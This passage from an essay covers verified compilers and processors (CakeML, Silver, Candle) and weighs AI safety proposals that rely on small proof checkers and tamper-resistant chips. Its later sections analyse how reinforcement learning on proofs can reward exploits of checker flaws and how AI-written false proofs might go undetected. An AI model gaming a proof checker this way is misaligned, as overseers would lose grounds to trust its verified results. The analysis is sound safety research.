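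Once the tools exist, verifying a small program takes little extra work. Kumar and colleagues verified one that counts how often each word occurs in a file. The proof of its main function took about 100 lines, and they also verified the few lines of code that read the file and print the result. According to Myreen, compiled CakeML programs run about as fast as those produced by other ML compilers.

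### The Silver processor

The operating system and the processor are the largest unverified items in that list. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, replaced most of both. They designed Silver, a simple 32-bit processor, and proved that its circuit carries out its instruction set. For every number *k* of instructions there is a number *m* of clock cycles for which

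registers and memory in the circuit after *m* cycles = registers and memory according to the instruction set after *k* instructions

The circuit takes several cycles per instruction, partly because it has to wait for memory. It is written in Verilog, a standard language for designing chips. Programs run on Silver without an operating system. Their input is in memory from the start, and short machine-code routines, each with a proof, do the reading and writing.

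Joining the proofs gives one theorem for each program. The theorem for a word-counting program assumes that the input is no larger than about 5 MB, the memory starts with the right contents, and the devices around the processor behave as modelled. Under these conditions, the Verilog circuit eventually halts after printing either the correct count or the beginning of it. If it reports success, the output is complete.

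Lööw and colleagues ran several programs on a reprogrammable chip, including the word counter, a proof checker for higher-order logic and the CakeML compiler. The table shows how Silver changes the trusted base.

| Part of the base | CakeML on an ordinary computer | CakeML on Silver |
|---|---|---|
| HOL4 and the specification | Trusted | Trusted |
| Compiler and memory management | Proved | Proved |
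| Input and output | Trusted | Partly proved |
| Processor design | Trusted | Proved, given a model of Verilog |
| Tools that turn the design into a chip | Trusted | Trusted |
| Physical chip and memory | Trusted | Trusted |

Input and output are only partly proved because they still depend on Linux, which runs on an ordinary ARM core on the same board. A Python script running there fills Silver's memory and prints the results. Lööw and colleagues chose this arrangement for convenience and think simpler equipment could replace it. The design tools are harder to remove. Vivado, an unverified commercial program, translates the Verilog into settings for the chip. Lööw later built a verified compiler that does part of this job, but Myreen notes that it accepts only some of the Verilog that Lööw's earlier tool produces.

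Silver is also very slow, taking about four hours to compile a one-line program that an Intel processor compiled in two to three seconds. It executes one instruction at a time, in order, so it lacks most of what makes commercial processors fast, but it also has no speculation for attacks such as Spectre to exploit. An earlier project, Verisoft, had verified a more advanced, out-of-order processor, but used an unverified tool to translate the design into Verilog.

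### Mistakes in the compiler's theorem

To connect the compiler to Silver, Lööw and colleagues had to prove that Silver met CakeML's assumptions about the machine it runs on. They found that the assumptions contradicted each other about how addresses are aligned in memory. The compiler's main theorem applied only to machines that met all the assumptions, and no machine could, so read strictly it had guaranteed nothing. The mistake was easy to fix, and there is no sign that it had caused the compiler to produce wrong code.

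The theorem's exception for running out of memory had hidden another fault. The first programs run on Silver stopped unexpectedly because the memory layout and start-up code were slightly wrong. The theorem counted a failed start-up check as running out of memory, so it still held even when a program never started.

Neither mistake was a soundness bug in HOL4, which had correctly accepted a theorem weaker than its readers believed. CakeML's developers had published their assumptions and argued that they were reasonable. Only the attempt to prove those assumptions exposed the contradiction, which is good evidence that listing assumptions, even carefully, is a poor substitute for proving them.

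### A proof assistant proved sound down to its machine code

*Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete proof assistant that runs on CakeML. Candle is a clone of HOL Light, verified in HOL4. Earlier work had proved the kernel's functions sound, but HOL Light users also write programs while it is running. Candle compiles each piece of the user's code, puts the result in its own memory and jumps to it, so the compiler and the loop that reads commands are part of the prover.

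Abrahamsson (2022), in *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, sets out the proof in three steps:

1. As in other LCF-style systems, only the kernel can create theorems. They remain valid whatever the user's code does with them, provided that the code passes some simple checks.
2. The command loop never reaches a state that the definition of CakeML leaves undefined. The developers didn't have to prove that it reads or displays what the user wants.
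3. The compiler's theorem carries both results down to the machine code.

The final theorem states that everything Candle outputs on one special channel follows from the rules of higher-order logic. Candle needs this channel because users can print any text, including text that looks like a theorem, and can replace the code that displays theorems. Output on the channel is hard to read, but it includes the definitions each theorem depends on.

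A user can easily lose this protection. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the special channel prints to the same place as ordinary output by default. A stranger's script could therefore print a convincing imitation of the channel's output. To separate the two, the user has to edit a C function that the proof doesn't cover and rebuild the system. Candle runs on Linux on an ordinary x86-64 processor, so the rest of its trusted base is the one Kumar and colleagues listed.

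Candle's proof covers the kinds of code that caused trouble in Lean in 2026. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* explains that CakeML has its own verified memory management and large-number arithmetic. Faults in Candle like Lean's overflowing reference counter or the defects in GMP would therefore contradict Candle's theorem.

The consistency of the logic remains an assumption even with a perfect implementation. Abrahamsson describes how John Harrison, who created HOL Light, used it to examine its own logic. Harrison could prove the logic consistent only by leaving out one axiom or by working in a stronger logic with a larger universe of sets. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent logic of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so users always have to trust some logic without proof.

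Candle is not yet a full replacement for HOL Light. In 2022 it ran most of HOL Light's start-up files and many of its libraries, but CakeML lacked some features that other files need. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) describes the system at greater length, and CakeML's developers now list Candle among their less active projects. Smaller checkers built with the same tools are in regular use. CakeML checkers check the answers at the annual competitions for SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true.

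### Labour, and proofs written by AI

The total labour behind this work is hard to estimate. Myreen writes that CakeML ran for several years without funding of its own and that people joined because it interested them. CakeML's website names more than 50 contributors, and its publication list has 58 entries from 2012 to 2026. Lööw and colleagues report that connecting software to Silver took significantly more work than they expected.

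Later projects have saved much of this effort by reusing the proofs. Kanabar built PureCake, a verified compiler for a language like Haskell, on top of CakeML without changing it. The publication list for 2026 includes verified compilers for Scheme and Dafny.

AI agents may now be reducing the effort needed for new proofs too. Levine (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, shared the abstract of a paper on Axon, a compiler whose code and Lean proofs Claude Code wrote in full. According to the abstract, the proofs eliminate any need to examine the verified code. Levine found it "a wee bit aggressive" to skip testing because of AI-written proofs, though the abstract lists testing among the methods used. His doubt is still reasonable, because the Silver team's experience shows that a checked theorem can mean less than it appears to, and Axon's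 proofs also depend on Lean, whose kernel turned out a few months later to have several soundness bugs.

Philipp's comparison of his AI agent with a junior developer also suggests large savings. Neither case is a controlled measurement, and neither extends below the compiler to a processor. AI has probably made proofs easier to write, but people still have to decide whether the specification and the hardware model are right. Those decisions will make up a larger share of the work as writing proofs takes less effort.

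### Checking with several independent tools

The other way to reduce how much a layer must be trusted is to run several tools that do the same job and accept only results on which they agree. Wheeler's double compilation applies this idea to compilers. This approach usually takes far less work than a proof, but it is less useful the more often the tools fail together.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson measured how often ordinary programs fail on the same inputs when they are written separately. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program was right on more than 99% of a million test inputs, and six made no errors. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent, and eight programs failed on two of those inputs.

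Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Their experiment used students and a single problem, so the factor of ten shouldn't be applied to proof checkers. Still, several Lean checkers have trouble with nested inductive types, which looks like a similar pattern.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that both accept the same bad proof is

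1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures have a shared cause, such as a rule that both authors misunderstood. That cause alone makes both checkers accept one bad proof in 10,000. The remaining failures add (0.9/1,000)², which is less than one in a million. In general, if each checker fails with probability *p* and a share *s* of its failures has a common cause, both fail with a probability of about

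*s* × *p* + ((1 − *s*) × *p*)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both checkers accept a bad proof |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

Even a 1% overlap makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely as it would be if the checkers failed independently. In the 10% case, adding one or even a hundred more checkers with the same misunderstanding would leave the chance at about one in 10,000. Adding one checker written from a different description of the logic would be better. None of these figures applies to a deliberate attack, because an attacker can combine unrelated bugs in one proof, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did.

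Proofs and independent tools can also support each other. A proof can rule out errors caused by a misunderstanding that several programmers share, unless the specification contains the same misunderstanding. The proof assumes that the chip works correctly, so running the checker on different machines guards against faults that the proof doesn't cover. CakeML's compiler produces code for six kinds of processor, so one verified checker could run on chips from several manufacturers. Kumar and colleagues also note that HOL4 can export its proofs for other programs to check, although they had not done this for their own example. If a separately written checker accepted the exported proof of Candle, users would no longer depend on HOL4's kernel alone.

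### The distance to a large neural network

CakeML and Silver show that proofs can remove whole layers from the trusted base, including the compiler, memory management and processor design. This goes further than seL4's binary validation, which removed only the compiler and linker. But some trust always remains, because a proof about a circuit can't ensure that a factory made the circuit correctly, and the proof itself needs a checker.

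None of the programs on CakeML's publication list is a large neural network. The closest entry, *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), is about checking claims about networks whose weights take only two values, not running those networks on a verified processor.

Silver could not hold a large model. Its 32-bit addresses cover at most about 4.3 gigabytes, while 100 billion weights need 100 gigabytes even at one byte each. Its instruction set has no floating-point arithmetic, so software would have to emulate every multiplication of fractional numbers on a processor that is already thousands of times too slow. CakeML's developers have worked on verified compilation of floating-point programs for ordinary processors, but none of the compiler's six targets is a graphics card.

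## The argument for small checkers in AI safety, and the objections

Nobody can yet run a large neural network entirely on verified layers, and several AI safety proposals try to make that unnecessary. In these proposals, a powerful but untrusted AI writes a program, a plan or a design, along with a proof that the output is safe. People may use the output only if a small checker accepts the proof.

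### Three premises

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, build on proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula put forward in 1998. Such a program comes with a proof that running it will meet a stated specification. Their argument has three premises:

1. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be enormous, but a checker only has to go through the finished proof step by step.
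2. The checker is small enough to trust. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a verifier for the proof language Metamath that consists of 300 lines of Python.
3. Nothing takes effect without passing the check. For instance, graphics cards would refuse to run a program without a proof, and DNA synthesisers would refuse to operate without one.

If all three hold, it doesn't matter how clever or hostile the AI is, because even a very intelligent AI can't prove a false statement. "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker," they write. Under this scheme, AI would discover useful methods and turn them into ordinary code. Most of the programs that run would be code of this kind rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify.

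Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper that Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, add a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. The verifier has to show that the AI meets a safety specification according to that model. The result can be a proof, or only an upper limit on the probability of harm. For proofs, they too say that people need to understand only a few hundred lines of verifier code. They also allow for errors in the model. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

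(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.01% per step, this is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has since included the idea, along with the goal of building verification chains "from the hardware level upward". In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which software worked out how a trained network added numbers, rewrote the method in Python and proved it correct for all numbers. Omohundro has said he is focusing on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. According to Lean's June 2026 slides, Tegmark's foundation is working with the messaging service Signal and Lean's developers to verify Signal's protocol and the code that implements it.

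### A working version

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a small version of the scheme that already works. They applied it to cryptographic code written in the programming language Rust:

1. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean.
2. Engineers write a specification or take one from a library.
3. People and AI provers write proofs that the translated code meets it.
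4. Lean's kernel checks every proof, whoever wrote it.

They write that, because of the last step, AI output "cannot compromise soundness". In February 2026 an AI prover called Aleph completed the proofs of two of the theorems. These state that the function that determines how far to shrink a problem in one round of a cryptographic protocol never returns an answer above either of two limits. Aleph broke the task into small lemmas and identified an assumption that one theorem didn't need. People still had to do the harder work of choosing specifications and finding the facts that stay true each time a loop repeats.

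The claim about soundness holds for a flawless kernel, but every version of Lean 4 at the time had the flaw that allowed the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, so a hostile prover could have compromised soundness. There is no sign that Aleph did, and its proofs are short enough to read.

Users of these proofs must also trust more than the kernel. An independent analysis found that Hax, one of the two translation tools, sometimes produces Lean code that means something different from the original Rust. Klaus and colleagues avoid the kinds of code where this happens. If a translation were wrong anyway, the kernel would correctly accept a theorem about a different program from the one that runs. A correct checker can also enforce the wrong specification. For example, a function that always returned zero would satisfy both of Aleph's theorems.

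### The layers under the 300 lines

The main objection to the argument is that only the checker is small. The Metamath verifier needs a Python interpreter, which is a far larger program, as well as an operating system and a processor. The argument works only if all of these are trustworthy, and the checker's line count is no evidence that they are.

Tegmark's toy example doesn't have a small checker either. It used Dafny, a verification language that Lean's developers describe in their slides as having "a vast TCB" (trusted computing base). They have an interest in saying so, because they were comparing Dafny with a competing tool built in Lean.

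Advocates of small checkers accept much of this. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the security of their system depends on the hardware that checks the proofs, and they list provable detection of tampering as an unsolved problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. They propose verifying the lower layers too, starting with simple sensors, memory devices and processors that come with proofs based on physics. This is consistent, but it expands the proposal from writing a 300-line checker to rebuilding the computer. Silver, the verified processor, is slow, which gives some idea of how much work remains.

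Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks many papers overstate what it can do. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says of the world-model approach that "you've just moved [the safety problem] around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world and that the verification is sound. He adds that conclusions about a neural network are irrelevant if they treat its rounded numbers as exact. Jia and Rinard exploited this error to fool a verifier.

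Tegmark and Omohundro also argue, more ambitiously, that proof is the only path to safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. But the theorem is about mathematical models, and proving a property in a model doesn't guarantee that the physical machine has it. Spectre attacks, for example, violate properties that are provable in a model without caches or clocks.

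A buyer also has to know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Checking this could mean taking it apart and comparing its circuits with the design. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine, so the company could show them a proof about one system and run another.

### A base that people already trust

One reply is that the checker doesn't make any of this worse. Someone who runs an AI's program without a checker already relies on the compiler, the operating system and the processor. Compare what they have to trust in each case:

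without a checker: base + AI

with a checker: base + checker + specification

Trusting a few thousand lines of code and a specification is usually better than trusting a powerful AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argue similarly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the real world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

This is convincing if people would have run the program anyway. But the proposals use the checker to justify running programs people would otherwise refuse to run, such as code from an AI much more capable than they are. The fair comparison is then with not running the code at all, so every weakness in the base counts against the checker. The base is also used in more demanding ways than before, as Lean's reference counter was.

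The checker can also add new layers, such as the translation tools that Klaus and colleagues use. Engineers have some control over these layers. For a privacy program that Amazon uses, a team wrote its own tool to turn Lean code into a running program, so the program's users have to trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler.

### Chips as the base of an international agreement

The reply fails when the trusted base belongs to someone else. Suppose two rival countries agree to limit how much computation they use to train AI models. Each may trust its own data centres but has no reason to trust the other's.

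Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are meant for this situation. In *Part II* of a three-part series about them, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe two components to add to AI chips. A guarantee processor monitors what the chip does and checks it against agreed rules, so that a developer can prove compliance without revealing its models. A secure enclosure protects the equipment against physical tampering. For claims about past use, the enclosure only needs to show visible evidence of tampering. For promises about future use, it must permanently disable the chip if someone breaks it open, because the owner may no longer care about being caught.

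One of their designs is a small checker in hardware. It puts the guarantee processor in the path of data entering and leaving the chip, perhaps by replacing the network card, so that inspectors don't have to trust the chip's internal workings. They still have to trust the guarantee processor and the enclosure, which sit in a building that the other side controls.

This is a much harder setting than a private laptop. Many chips run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne explain that an attacker can sometimes make a chip accept a forged signature by disturbing the power supply at the exact moment the chip checks it. Tegmark and Omohundro cited Intel's protected execution areas as an existing step towards secure hardware, but attacks such as TEE.fail have since extracted signing keys from such areas.

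Both sides also need to know that the guarantee processor has no backdoor. Petrie and Aarne want an open design that outsiders can audit, though someone would still have to show that each chip matches the design.

Time is another problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready by 2027, before the largest new data centres were finished. But they estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster, but an owner could detach those parts more easily.

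For claims about past use, the enclosure doesn't have to be perfect, because large-scale cheating requires tampering with many chips. If a country tampers with 1% of its chips and inspectors examine 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip, provided tampering always leaves marks they can recognise. This is useful evidence for an agreement, but the guarantee is statistical, like that from tests, and it depends on inspectors getting into the building.

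### What untrusted input can reach

Another reply is that a defect matters only if untrusted input can reach it. A Lean file can run programs on the user's computer, so its author can attack almost anything there, whereas a proof exported as plain data can only make the checker read it and carry out logical steps.

This is the most useful of the replies because engineers can act on it, by accepting data instead of code and keeping the format simple. It also explains why a huge base can be safe enough in practice. But the part of the base that untrusted input can reach is seldom as small as the checker. At least half of the soundness bugs confirmed in Lean in the summer of 2026 would have got past a kernel running in a separate process, and a small ZIP file was enough to corrupt memory beneath lean-zip.

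The reply also covers only attacks that arrive through the checker's input. A faulty processor core can corrupt a result without any attacker. An AI that helps write compilers or firmware can affect the base directly, so a rule against AI writing the proof checker would have to extend to everything beneath the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro also want operating systems to consist of proof-carrying code, most of which AI would write. The checker might then run on an operating system that an earlier run of the same checker had approved. As with a compiler that compiles itself, the first run needs a base from another source.

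### Repairs that come too late

Defenders of small checkers can also point out that each flaw needs fixing only once. When someone finds a bug in a shared kernel, the developers repair it for every user, as Lean's developers did in 2026, and anyone can recheck old proofs. A company that writes its own safety checks doesn't get this help from outsiders.

This works well for mathematics, where a false theorem does little harm before somebody withdraws it, but less well if the checker has already let a laboratory make a dangerous molecule. Hardware is also slower to repair, and manufacturers don't plan to fix every weakness.

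Developers increasingly train AI systems by reinforcement learning on proofs, rewarding the model whenever the checker accepts its answer. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this as a way to build expert provers. They expect it to be relatively safe because the model would interact only with a theorem prover and have no meaningful influence on the outside world. But if the checker has a flaw, the training also rewards proofs that exploit it.

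A rare exploit can come to dominate training. Suppose a model makes a million attempts at very hard theorems. In 999,000 attempts it tries an honest proof and succeeds once in 100,000, which earns about 10 rewards. In the other 1,000 it tries an exploit and succeeds once in ten, which earns 100. About 91% of the rewards go to exploits, although the model tried them only 0.1% of the time, and training makes it try them more often. The danger is greatest when honest proofs rarely succeed. If a statement is false, it has no honest proof, so every reward goes to an exploit. Software that translates mathematics from ordinary language into Lean will produce some false statements by mistake.

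Repairing the checker stops further rewards for the exploit but doesn't remove what the model has learned. Developers could reduce the risk by including statements they know to be false, since any accepted proof of one would reveal a flaw. They could also require several independent kernels to agree before giving a reward. Neither measure catches every exploit, and a model that learned to get past all the checks would be especially good at deceiving people.

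### A bet on a false proof

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether this kind of deception will succeed within a year. For the bet to resolve as yes, all of the following must happen:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, the tool that checks a submission against a trusted statement.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
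- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, either because it exploits a weakness in Lean or because its statement subtly differs from what it should say.

The loser pays the winner's chosen charity. Both sides expect more soundness bugs and expect AI systems to cheat, but they disagree about how long a cheat can stay hidden.

A researcher with a background in computer security bet on yes. He argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He thinks it is unclear whether someone asked OpenAI's models to find all the bugs the company reported, or whether the models found some while trying to earn rewards. Because of his experience in security, he also expects attacks that nobody imagined, including ones that use the physics of the chip.

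A programmer who reviews Lean metaprograms for a living bet on no. He argues that exploits are fragile and that Lean gives experts many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For example, the malformed declaration in the false Collatz disproof immediately produces an error when written as ordinary source code. Exploits also tend to need conspicuous commands, and experts can safely examine the exported data without running a stranger's code. He worries most about a flaw hidden in an enormous proof, since AI systems can now write 100 million lines.

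His case is strong for short proofs, but experts would have far more to search in a proof of millions of lines, and 48 hours is not long. The result of the bet could also mislead. A yes could come from a badly worded statement, which would not be evidence about the kernel. The bet counts only flaws that somebody discovers, so a deception that nobody noticed within the year would count as a no.

### Disagreements about facts and about standards

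Some of these disputes are factual. As people keep searching, it will become clearer whether AI systems find flaws in Lean faster than its developers repair them. Engineers can test whether an enclosure withstands attack by a well-funded laboratory. Whether anyone can model biology well enough to prove a DNA sequence harmless is also a factual question, and Hatfield-Dodds is right that present science is very far from being able to do so.

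Other disputes are about how much assurance is enough. Tegmark and Omohundro want protection against a superintelligent adversary and regard mathematical proof as the only absolutely trustworthy information. By that standard, even one unverified layer is unacceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a lower standard, a limit on the probability of harm. In his talk, Tegmark also invokes a lower standard than proof when he compares AI to medicines, which companies may not sell without quantitative safety bounds. Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to be one method among several.

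The acceptable cost is also a matter of judgement. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers of AI chips might tolerate 1 to 2% extra cost for hardware guarantees in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required them, and 20% with support at the highest levels. Two people could agree about every known flaw in Lean and still disagree about whether to use it, if one wants fewer bugs in a messaging app and the other wants to contain a hostile AI.
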